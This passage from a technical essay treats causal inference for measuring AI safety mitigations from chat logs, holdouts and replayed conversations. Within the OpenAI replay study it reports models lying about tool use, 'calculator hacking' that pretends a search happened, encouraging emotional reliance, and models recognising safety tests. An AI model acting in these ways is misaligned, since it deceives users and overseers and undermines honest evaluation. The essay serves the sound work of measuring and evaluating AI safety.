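All the formulas so far assume that the outcome of a chat depends only on whether that chat had the mitigation. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. It can happen when people who have been blocked return under a new account.

Suppose 1,000 people each send one dangerous request, and 40% of such requests get a harmful answer when no classifier is running. The developer runs a classifier on half of the accounts, where it blocks every dangerous request. The 500 people without the classifier receive 200 harmful answers. Of the 500 people with it, 300 try again from a new account. Half of the new accounts also have the classifier, so 150 people are blocked again and give up. The other 150 receive 60 harmful answers.

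An analyst who compares the two halves finds 260 harmful answers without the classifier and none with it, and concludes that running it everywhere would prevent 520. It would actually prevent 400, the number there would have been with no classifier. The partial release prevented only 140 harmful answers, not the 200 the developer probably expected.

Interference can also make a mitigation look weaker than it is. If staff ban every account belonging to a person the classifier catches, harm drops in the comparison group too, because some of the banned accounts didn't have the classifier.

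One remedy is to compare larger units, such as countries or groups of linked accounts, assuming people rarely move between them. This leaves far fewer units to compare. A log of 100 million chats from 40 countries has only 40, and the countries may differ in many other ways.

### What an analyst can test

Leaving an arrow out of a graph implies that some variables are independent given others, which an analyst can test against data. Mohan and Pearl show which of these independences can still be tested when values are missing. A sufficient condition is that the independence still holds among records in which all the variables involved are present.

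Suppose both risk levels and harm labels have gaps, and an analyst assumes that the data are MAR given the mitigation setting. Among chats with a recorded risk level and the same setting, labels should then be missing equally often at high and low risk. In the earlier example they were missing for 50% of high-risk chats and 10% of low-risk ones, so the assumption is wrong. The failed test suggests adding an arrow X → R_Y to the graph. Passing the test would not have proved that the data are MAR. Mohan and Pearl prove that MAR can be tested in this way when at least two variables have gaps, but not when only one does.

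No such test can detect whether harm affects its own missingness (Y → R_Y), which is the main worry with deleted chats. The analyst would have to compare harm in chats with and without labels, but harm is unknown in the chats without labels. Imputing the missing labels doesn't help. If the imputation model assumes that similar chats are equally harmful whether or not they have a label, the completed log will match that assumption. Mohan and Pearl warn that a distribution recovered under an assumption always satisfies that assumption.

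### Several graphs, one log

Even with complete data, different graphs can imply the same independences. Two graphs are equivalent in this sense if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not themselves connected (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009, *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*).

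Maathuis and colleagues compute the effect separately in each equivalent graph. In the running example, arrows connect all three pairs of variables, so no collider can be used to tell the graphs apart. Six graphs fit the data equally well, and together they give three different values for the effect.

| What the graph assumes | Number of graphs | Effect of the mitigation on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level affects the mitigation, and both affect the response | 1 | −1.45 points |
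| The mitigation affects both the risk level and the response | 2 | +3.51 points |
| The response affects the mitigation | 3 | 0 |

Maathuis and colleagues use the smallest absolute value as a lower bound on the size of the effect. Here it is zero, so the data alone don't show that the mitigation has any effect. They designed the method to choose which of a bacterium's many genes to test in experiments, where even a rough ranking is useful.

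Timestamps help much more than extra chats would. *Minimal Enumeration of All Possible Total Effects in a Markov Equivalence Class* (2020) explains that knowing one variable came before another can determine the direction of an arrow. If the detector scored the user's message before the router acted, and the model answered afterwards, only the first row of the table remains possible.

That conclusion still assumes no hidden confounders. *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2019) drops this assumption. Its algorithm starts from a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the graphs that fit the observed independences, including those with hidden common causes. Circles mark the uncertain ends of arrows. The algorithm returns a formula only if that formula is correct in all of those graphs. It is complete, so when it fails, no such formula exists.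 A 2022 extension by Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues, *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence*, covers effects within a subgroup, such as high-risk chats.

The algorithm needs some pairs of variables to be independent, so it would fail with only X, A and Y, which are all related. Suppose the log also includes server load, and heavy load sometimes stops the router from acting. If hidden intent affected both the router and the response, the mitigation would be a collider between load and intent. Load and harm would then be related among chats with the same mitigation setting and risk level. Finding no such relation would be evidence against the hidden confounder, even though the log doesn't record intent. This inference assumes that no opposing influences cancel out, and a small log could easily miss a weak relation.

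### Learning the graph from incomplete data

Causal discovery programs estimate the graph from the data. Some test for independences, and others assume a particular mathematical form for the relationships. Dropping incomplete records can cause errors in both. For example, if graders skip long chats, and both the user's language and the risk level affect length, then language and risk level may be unrelated in the full log but related among labelled chats. This happens because length is a collider and labelling depends on it. The program may then add a false arrow between them.

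Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data*, prove that if complete data would determine the causal graph, incomplete data also determine it under three conditions: one value's absence does not cause another's, no variable directly causes its own missingness, and there are no hidden confounders. Usage logs could easily break the last two conditions, for example if users delete chats because of what they contain, or if users' unrecorded intent affects several of the logged variables.

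They also tested ten methods on simulated data. In linear systems of ten variables, three of which had missing values, they removed the incomplete records and ran DirectLiNGAM, a standard method. It averaged 2.5 errors per graph with 1,000 records and 6.8 with 20,000, presumably because a larger sample makes false associations easier to detect. A version that gives more weight to complete records resembling the incomplete ones averaged 2.0 errors with 1,000 records and 2.3 with 20,000.

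The results were much worse in nonlinear systems of the same size. With 10,000 records, even the best method's graphs gave the wrong effect for about 36 of the 90 ordered pairs of variables. Filling in the missing values first isn't a safe alternative, because simple imputation can create false associations, as Ceriscioli and colleagues show. A developer could use discovery software to find arrows to recheck, but shouldn't use its output as the final graph.

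### Giving arrows probabilities

An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists may still be able to estimate how likely it is. Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks*, start from such probabilities, which can come from experts or statistical tests. Among the graphs in which the effect is identifiable, they search for the one with the highest total probability, counting the graph itself and every graph formed by removing some of its arrows. A formula that is valid for a graph stays valid when arrows are removed, so this total is a lower bound on the probability that the formula is correct.

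Suppose a router's engineers think there is a 30% chance that unrecorded intent affects the flag, a 20% chance that the flag affects harm other than through the choice of model, and a 40% chance that intent affects which model answers. If these are independent, and intent is the only possible hidden confounder, the back-door formula has a 70% chance of being valid. The front-door formula is valid only if the second and third effects are both absent, and the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. The analyst should prefer the back-door formula, but there is a 16% chance that neither is valid.

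The search is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and Akbari and colleagues also offer approximations. In their own small example, the selected formula had only a 10% probability of being valid. Their method selects one formula rather than averaging the effects estimated by several, so a developer who publishes the resulting estimate should also publish the probability that the formula is valid.

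### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, take a different approach. They leave the hidden confounder in the graph and calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. Their robustness value, RV, is a percentage. A confounder that explains this share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome would reduce the estimate to zero. "Remaining" means what the variables already in the regression don't explain. The calculation needs only the regression's t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and its degrees of freedom (df), roughly the number of records:

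f = |t| / √df
RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

On the complete invented log, a linear regression of harm on the mitigation and the risk level estimates a reduction of 2.07 percentage points. This is larger than the 1.45 from back-door adjustment because the regression gives more weight to high-risk chats. The absolute t-value is 14.8, so f = 14.8 / 316 = 0.047, and the robustness value is 4.6%. A log ten times as long would raise the t-value to about 47 but leave the robustness value unchanged.

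An analyst can judge whether 4.6% is reassuring by comparing it with a recorded confounder such as the risk level, which explains 31% of the variation in the mitigation and 4.8% of the variation in harm that the mitigation leaves unexplained. An unrecorded confounder that strong would shift the estimate by about three times the estimate's size, so the result is fragile if such a confounder might exist. A confounder that explained only 1% of the remaining variation in harm would have to explain 18% of the remaining variation in the mitigation to bring the estimate to zero.

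The comparison is only a guide. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that recorded variables need not indicate how much bias unrecorded ones cause. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this a conundrum, because decision makers want to know how robust an estimate is, but answering them usually requires judging directly how large a bias is plausible. If a developer switched the mitigation on country by country, the analyst would also need the sensitivity analysis for grouped treatments in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026).

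Young and Dillon checked this kind of analysis against a randomized experiment. In December 2022 Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random sample of devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. The researchers estimated the feature's effects from the volunteers' data and compared those estimates with the experiment's results.

| | General performance measure | Outcome the feature targeted |
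|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| Verdict of the sensitivity analysis | Fragile | Robust |
| Estimate from volunteers' data | Matched the experiment | 54% fall, against a true 43% |

The estimate that looked fragile was right, but something unrecorded had exaggerated the robust-looking estimate of the targeted effect by a quarter. The targeted effect was so large that no plausible confounder could have reduced it to zero, so sensitivity analysis correctly showed that the feature worked. The usual test couldn't have shown that the size was right, because it is only for checking whether confounding could explain away the whole effect.

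Young and Dillon therefore recommend testing other thresholds, such as the cost of the treatment. In the invented log, a confounder of only 2.3% would be enough to halve the estimated reduction. They also suggest checking how well the recorded variables predict the outcome. Their predictions of the targeted outcome among devices with the feature were barely better than chance, a sign that something important was missing.

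### An outcome the mitigation can't affect

A negative-control outcome is one that the mitigation cannot have changed but the suspected confounder would affect. If the analyst's formula gives a nonzero effect of the mitigation on this outcome, the formula is biased.

For a router, the analyst could use harmful responses from the month before its launch. Suppose that, after adjustment for risk level, the rate of harmful responses that month was 0.6 percentage points higher in accounts the router later covered than in accounts it didn't. The router did not exist yet, so the gap must have another cause, and hidden intent is an obvious candidate. If the same gap would have persisted after the launch without the router, an estimated reduction of 1.45 points should be 2.05. This correction is a form of difference-in-differences.

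Spelling mistakes in the model's answers would be a useless control, because a user's harmful intent probably doesn't affect them. Earlier harm is also a poor control if the router reads earlier chats, as it might with OpenAI's safety summaries. The earlier chat would then help determine whether the mitigation was applied, so a gap could appear without any hidden confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett call such tests placebo tests, and add that a clean result is consistent with there being no hidden confounder but doesn't rule one out.

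### Worst-case bounds for deleted chats

The analyst can calculate the most extreme possibilities for deleted chats without guessing why users deleted them. In the deletion example, with the mitigation off, 405 of the 81,000 low-risk chats are labeled harmful and users deleted another 405. Of the 2,000 high-risk chats, 200 are labeled harmful and users deleted another 200.

If every deleted chat was harmless, the harm rates are 405 / 81,000 = 0.5% and 200 / 2,000 = 10%. If every one was harmful, they are 1% and 20%. Weighting by the shares of low-risk and high-risk chats gives

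lowest rate with the mitigation off: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%
highest rate with the mitigation off: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

None of the chats with the mitigation on are missing, and their harm rate is 1.45%. So the mitigation may do nothing or may halve harm. Chance variation widens the range by about 0.2 percentage points at each end.

Adding assumptions narrows the range. For instance, it seems reasonable to assume that deleted chats were at least as likely to be harmful as similar chats that users kept. The table gives the effect estimated from the same log under this and other assumptions.

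| Assumption about deleted chats | Effect of the mitigation (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −1.45 to 0 |
| At least as harmful as similar chats that remain | −1.45 to −0.11 |
| Exactly as harmful as similar chats that remain | −0.11 |
| Risk level affects deletion only through the response | −1.45 |

The last two assumptions each give a single number, and these numbers are near opposite ends of the range.

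Worst-case bounds are useful here because users deleted few chats. The range for a harm rate is as wide as the share of missing labels, weighted by risk level. When graders skipped 10% of low-risk chats and 50% of high-risk ones, the range was 14 points wide for each setting, and the effect could have been anywhere from −14.9 to +13.1 points.

The same approach achieves almost nothing against confounding. Each chat shows the outcome under only one setting, so half of the relevant outcomes are always missing. If an analyst assumes nothing about why the mitigation was on, the complete invented log is consistent with any effect from −17.4 to +82.6 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so estimating the effect more precisely requires some assumption about confounding.

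### Whether to draw a doubtful graph

An analyst should arguably draw a graph even when it is doubtful, because the alternative is to use one without saying so. The raw comparison, in which the mitigation looks harmful by 3.51 points, relies on a graph without confounders. When OpenAI credited its model update alone with a 65% improvement in mental health conversations, it implicitly left out arrows from the other changes that autumn. Once the graph is on paper, a colleague can point to a missing arrow and test it or calculate its consequences. Cinelli and Hazlett make a similar case for sensitivity analysis, which shifts the dispute from whether the assumptions are perfect to how much confounding would matter.

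Publishing a causal graph only helps if somebody checks it. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that clearly set out a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis. A published graph could likewise go unchecked and just make the estimate next to it look more scientific.

The opposing worry is that a formula derived from a wrong graph gives false precision. Jaber and colleagues warn that forcing a single diagram on a problem can lead to false assumptions and misleading conclusions. In the deletion example, imputation under the wrong graph gave a narrow interval far from the true effect, and trusting that interval would have been worse than having no estimate.

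But this objection is a weak argument for returning to raw comparisons. In Young and Dillon's data, the raw comparison was clearly wrong for the general outcome, while careful adjustment matched the experiment. For the targeted outcome, adjustment failed, but the raw comparison was about equally far off. The objection does rule out reporting one graph's estimate as if the graph were known to be right.

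A developer with the deletion log could instead report the whole range, from no effect to a halving of harm. If the risk level is the only confounder, the range supports keeping a mitigation that has few downsides, since even the worst case shows no increase in harm beyond chance variation. It wouldn't justify advertising a 50% reduction, or removing another safeguard on the assumption that harm has halved. For decisions like these, the developer would need new data, such as labels made before users can delete anything or a small randomised comparison.

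## What small experiments and replayed conversations add

In a randomised holdout, the developer leaves the mitigation off for a small random share of accounts and switches it on for the rest. A then depends only on chance, so no arrow in the causal graph points to it, not even from unrecorded intent. P(Y=1 | A=1) therefore equals P(Y=1 | do(A=1)), and the analyst can compare the two groups directly.

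### How many conversations a holdout needs

The usual formula for the number of conversations in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates without and with the mitigation. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 0.05% to 0.025%,

n = 7.85 × (0.00049975 + 0.00024994) / 0.00025² ≈ 94,000

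Those 94,000 conversations would contain about 47 harmful responses without the mitigation and 24 with it. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a drop from 0.05% to 0.04%, takes about 706,000 conversations per group.

The developer should assign whole accounts, since otherwise the same person could have the mitigation in one chat and not in the next. But the formula assumes that conversations are independent, and one person's chats tend to resemble each other. With five conversations per account and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the required number rises from 94,000 to about 132,000. Grading errors also increase it. With the imperfect grader from the earlier example (90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity), each group would need about 415,000 conversations even if they were independent.

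A developer needs fewer conversations if the detector runs in both groups but the system acts on it in only one. In the invented log of 100,000 chats, the router acts on 17% of conversations. An analyst who compares all conversations needs about 5,300 per group to detect its effect. If the detector also records which holdout conversations it would have routed, about 2,600 per group are enough, and graders only have to label the roughly 430 flagged conversations in each group. This works as long as the mitigation has no effect on conversations the detector doesn't flag.

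Randomisation doesn't fix missing labels. If users deleted harmful chats as in the earlier example, the holdout's true harm rate of 2.9% would appear as 1.47%, against 1.45% with the mitigation. The developer still has to grade responses before users can delete them.

### Leaving people without a safeguard

A holdout deliberately withholds the mitigation from some conversations. If the mitigation cuts the rate of harmful responses from 0.05% to 0.025%, a holdout of 94,000 conversations contains about 24 harmful responses that the mitigation would have prevented. When those responses concern suicide, the harm is serious, and the people harmed probably never agreed to take part in the experiment.

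The best justification for a holdout is real doubt about whether the mitigation works. A more cautious model might repeat warnings until people in distress give up on it, in which case the people in the holdout are better off. Medical trials rely on a similar condition, called equipoise. A developer probably couldn't meet this condition for a classifier that blocks instructions for biological weapons. A holdout would also be a poor test of that classifier, because the outcome is far too rare.

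The developer can also leave fewer people unprotected. With four protected conversations for every unprotected one, the holdout needs about 71,000 conversations instead of 94,000. Adding more protected conversations can't reduce the holdout below about 63,000.

Another option is to randomise only where the developer is unsure what to do. If a classifier blocks requests with risk scores above 0.8, the developer could block at random between 0.7 and 0.9 and keep the existing rule elsewhere. The most dangerous requests would still be blocked, and the log would have overlap, meaning both blocked and unblocked requests at the same scores, which a fixed threshold rules out. The result applies only to scores in that range, but those are the scores that matter when deciding whether to move the threshold.

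Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid holdouts. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, lists the engineering work, the upkeep of an old model and the worse product that some users get. Companies typically reserve long holdouts for the changes they expect to matter most.

In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the mitigation, but at a randomly assigned time. The analyst compares accounts that already have it with accounts still waiting in the same week, so events that affect everyone that week cancel out. The order has to be random because if the developer starts with the countries where it expects the least trouble, country becomes a confounder. Once the last group has the mitigation, there is no comparison group left to show whether the benefit lasts.

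A staggered rollout can leave more people unprotected than a holdout. Suppose a product has a million conversations a week, and the developer adds a fifth of the accounts each week. Over the first four weeks, two million conversations take place without the mitigation. At the rates above, an immediate release would have prevented about 500 harmful responses in those conversations, compared with 24 in the holdout. The staggered design is easiest to defend when the developer has to release gradually anyway, for example because it lacks computing capacity or fears that the mitigation has faults.

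### When Facebook's logs met Facebook's experiments

If carefully adjusted logs gave the same answers as experiments, developers could skip the holdouts. Advertising is a good place to check this because platforms run many experiments and use algorithms that choose who sees an ad partly by predicting how each person will respond, much as a router selects conversations it predicts will go wrong.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, studied 15 experiments on Facebook covering 500 million user records. Facebook withheld each campaign's ads from a randomly chosen control group, showing the ad with the next-best bid in their place. The researchers then estimated the same effects by matching and regression, without the control group. In half of the experiments, every method misestimated the percentage increase in purchases by a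 factor of about three. Most of the errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates.

They also calculated how strong an unrecorded variable would have to be to explain the errors. For some campaigns, it would have to explain more than all the recorded variables together. An analyst who estimates a hidden confounder's strength by comparing it with recorded variables, as in Cinelli and Hazlett's method, could therefore badly underestimate it.

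Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* (2022) with 663 experiments, more than 5,000 recorded features per user and deep learning models. One of their methods was double machine learning, which Frauen and colleagues recommend for language model logs. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage increase in how often people who saw the ad took an action, compared with how often they would have taken it without seeing the ad.

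| Action | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was clearly better than matching, but it still overstated the median lift for final steps almost fivefold. Bias this large would hide the effects of many mitigations.

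Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. An auction decides which ad a person sees, and Facebook did not keep the details of each auction, so analysts lacked the inputs that determined the treatment. The researchers cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that had detailed bidding records, used a different method and matched an experiment's result. This supports the earlier advice to store every input a router uses at the moment it decides. Those inputs are probably easier to store than the details of billions of auctions a day, so a developer may be able to do better than Facebook, but it would need an experiment to find out.

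The one success in the Windows study also depended on technical choices. When Young and Dillon did not tune their machine-learning models on held-out data, some estimates were as biased as the raw comparison. An analyst without an experiment would have no direct way to detect this bias.

### A small experiment combined with replay

Replay means running a model on stored conversation openings to see how it would have answered. For a mitigation such as a safer model, the developer can run the old and new models on the same openings. Users don't see the results, so the developer can observe responses with the mitigation off without leaving anyone unprotected. If a classifier blocked a request, the developer can also run the main model on it privately to get the answer the classifier prevented.

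Replay can't show how a person would have reacted, so *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines it with a small experiment. The paper's graph has five variables: the conversation's opening X, the user's hidden state U, the chosen model A, the response M and the outcome Y. The opening can affect everything that follows. The hidden state affects both the choice of model and the outcome, so comparisons between models in the logs are confounded. In one of the paper's examples, a reader who likes short summaries picks a model known for them and then rates it highly.

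Two arrows are missing from the graph. The hidden state has no direct effect on the response, because the model sees only the opening. The model has no direct effect on the outcome, because the user reacts only to the text. Under these assumptions the argument goes as follows:

1. In the experiment, a random draw picks the model, so the choice of model carries no information about the user's hidden state.
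2. The response depends only on the opening, the model and chance. Among users with the same opening, it therefore carries no information about the hidden state either.
3. The average outcome in the experiment after opening x and response m, written r*(x, m), is therefore free of confounding.
4. Replay shows which responses model a gives to opening x, and how often.

The model's value for that opening is the average of r* over its replayed responses:

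q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn from model a's responses to x

Averaging q(x, a) over all openings gives the model's overall value. The theorem identifies the effect without using the log, though the log can make the estimate more precise.

For example, suppose people in distress get either a supportive answer or a curt refusal. In a small experiment, 10% of people feel worse after a supportive answer and 30% after a refusal. In replayed conversations of this kind, the ordinary model gives a supportive answer 40% of the time and the careful model 80%. The share of people who feel worse is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22% with the ordinary model and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% with the careful one.

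The experiment could identify both figures without replay, because the theorem covers only models that were in the experiment, and the analyst could compare those models' users directly. Replay helps because a label on one response provides information about every model that might give a similar response, which matters when the experiment has only a few dozen labels.

Several features of real chatbots would break the assumptions:

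- The theorem covers a single response from a model without memory. In a longer chat, the user's second message depends on both their hidden state and the first response.
- OpenAI's safety summaries carry information between chats, so the stored opening would have to include them.
- Anthropic's product labels answers that come from a different model, and a user may react to the label and not just to the text.
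- Replay has to reproduce the live product, including its instructions and tools.
- The people in the experiment must have the same mix of openings as the people the developer wants to know about.

### Why the log alone can't replace the experiment

The same graph meets the front-door condition among conversations with the same opening. The text carries the model's whole effect on the outcome, and the user's hidden state has no direct influence on the text. In principle, the analyst could then find the effect from the log without any experiment:

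P(y | do(a), x) = Σ_m P(m | a, x) Σ_a′ P(y | m, a′, x) P(a′ | x)

The problem is the term P(y | m, a′, x), the probability of the outcome after a particular text m. The formula needs this term for every model a′ that users chose, including models that didn't write the text. In the earlier front-door example, M was just which model answered, and the log had cases of every combination.

Almost every long text in the log appears only once, because even if a model had only two equally likely options at each word, it could write a 100-word response in about 10³⁰ ways. An analyst who knows the text can therefore tell which model the user chose, but no user in the log got the same text from the other model. If people react badly to a response, the analyst can't tell whether the text caused the reaction or whether people who choose that model would have reacted badly to anything.

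Short stock refusals are an exception, since two models can produce exactly the same sentence. An analyst might create similar overlap for all responses by sorting them into a few types, such as refusal, referral to a hotline and full answer, so that each type occurs with both models. But the careful model's refusals may be kinder than the ordinary model's, and that difference affects people without changing the type. The graph would then need a direct arrow from A to Y, which would violate the front-door condition.

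The formula of Jin and Syrgkanis works even if two models write different texts, because the experiment has already removed the confounding. But it requires an outcome for every replayed response, and people will have reacted to almost none of those exact texts, so the analyst has to fit a model that predicts reactions to new texts from reactions to similar ones.

### How much the log helped

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of fitting that model. In their main benchmark, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles, and a language model scored the summaries. Their measure was regret, the average loss in score from using the system a method recommends for an article instead of the best one. The table shows regret for three methods under the simpler of two scoring rules, and lower numbers are better.

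| Method | 2,000 log records, 20 experimental labels | 2,000 log records, 200 labels | 20,000 log records, 20 labels | 20,000 log records, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Both, with weights chosen by cross-validation | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

Using the log helped with 20 labels, but with 200 the experiment alone did slightly better than the methods that used it. Most of these gaps are tiny, however. With 20 labels, the experiment-only method had a regret of 0.0170 in one set of runs and 0.0140 in the other. Because this method ignores the log, that difference presumably comes from chance, and it is larger than most of the differences between methods.

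The log-only method also did surprisingly well given its confounding. The researchers built both the logs and the experiments by resampling the same stored summaries, so confounding may have been milder in the benchmark than in a real product. In a second benchmark, on software repair, the best method depended on how much weight the score gave to fixing the bug. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any choice of model with a live randomised test.

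The experiments were also too small to be useful for rare harms. At a harm rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 200 conversations has about a one in ten chance of containing a harmful response. A developer would have to label risky conversations at a higher rate than others, then correct for the difference in sampling rates.

### OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations

The experiment is necessary because the outcome depends on the user. If Y is instead a grader's verdict on the response, it depends only on the text the grader reads, so replaying conversations and grading the new responses can be enough. Williams and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI with the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations described earlier, which exclude business traffic, among other things. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next response. Another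 model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content, encouraging emotional reliance and lying about the use of tools. After the new model's release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

Replay was good at predicting which behaviours would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover only nine of the 20 categories. In those nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the usual tests in 7 (54%). This is a small sample, and three of the usual tests' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had scored zero failures. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests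 in 16. Across all 20 categories, replay was right in 84% of the larger changes.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared replay's predictions with the assumption that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9.

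The researchers registered their hypotheses before the release. They revised their forecasts after the release, but before looking at the real rates. They later found that they had copied one of the old rates incorrectly, as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000. This mistake made replay look better, and the final result corrects it. Without the registration and the published correction, readers could easily have judged the method too favourably.

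| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate of this behavior was 21 times the forecast. The forecast for emotional reliance is more worrying for safety, because a developer that relied on it would have expected no deterioration. That forecast was slightly below the old rate, and the real rate was about two and a half times higher.

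To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations. Apart from chance, only the replay environment could make those results differ from GPT-5.4's real rates. The environment was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The problem was probably a difference in the software that generated the responses, which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

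Errors in the replay environment do less damage when the developer wants to know the effect of a change. If the old and new models both answer the openings in the same environment, some of the distortion can cancel out. The direction forecasts relied on such comparisons, which may be why they worked better than the forecasts of rates. But the distortion may not cancel out if, for example, a faulty browser tool affects one model's behaviour more than the other's.

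Models may behave differently when they recognise a safety test, and replay also reduces this problem. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether conversations were tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

People outside OpenAI can use the method too. Forecasts based on conversation openings from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

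Rare harms are easier to measure in replay than in a holdout, because the developer can choose which openings to use. If a detector can find the riskiest 1% of openings, and all harmful responses occur there, an overall harm rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% among those openings. Detecting a halving of the harm rate would then take about 900 of those openings for each model, instead of 94,000 random conversations. This approach misses harm that arises in openings the detector scores as low-risk, or in situations absent from past conversations.

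A replay also covers just one response. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. But a mitigation that affects people mainly through long conversations, such as reminders to take a break, would still need a test with real users.

### Rates that drift without a new model

Williams and colleagues also tracked how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. An analyst comparing rates before and after an update could therefore easily mistake ordinary drift for the update's effect.

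OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions and other settings during each deployment, which may explain some of the weekly movement. Some of it must also be chance. The GPT-5.1 sample had about 50,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear in about five of them, and that count could double or halve by chance.

For the categories that varied most, by contrast, changes between models were larger than changes within one model's deployment. Drift is therefore a less convincing explanation for a very large fall after an update than for a fall of 20% or 30%. A holdout or a replay avoids the problem of drift because both versions handle conversations from the same week.

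### Uneven improvement within one version

When everyone has received a new model and nobody kept the old one, Tribbia can still make a comparison because a new model rarely improves equally at everything. If it gets much better at coding and only a little better at fiction, programmers experience a bigger improvement than novelists.

For each user, the method computes an average quality score:

Q = Σ_c w_c × q_c

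where w_c is the share of the person's use that falls in category c, and q_c is the version's quality in that category. The analyst subtracts the average Q of all users on the same version, then tests whether people with higher scores use the product more. Comparing people on the same version removes the effect of publicity or a season that influences everyone equally. The shares w_c come from the weeks before the update, because people may shift towards tasks that the new model does well.

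Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks. It recovered 81–88% of the true effect on the number of days people were active, compared with 63% when ignoring versions and 62% when using people's current task shares. The method fell short because a few weeks of use give only a rough picture of someone's habits. A standard correction for this raised the estimate to 1.017, where the true value was 1, but it made other results worse. For session length, it moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459, where the true value was 0.4.

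The simulation could not test the main assumption because the simulated users were built to satisfy it. The assumption is that people's mix of tasks is unrelated to other changes in their behaviour, once the analyst accounts for the version and a few user characteristics. Real programmers and novelists might violate it by changing their habits at different times for reasons unrelated to the model.

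A developer could adapt the method to safety by scoring safety instead of quality and measuring harm instead of engagement. The assumption would then be harder to believe, because people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health differ from people who use it for code, and their risk of harm may change with events in their lives. Keeping engagement as the outcome would be worse, because a safer model may encourage a lonely user to call a friend, and a drop in that person's use of the chatbot could mean that the mitigation worked.
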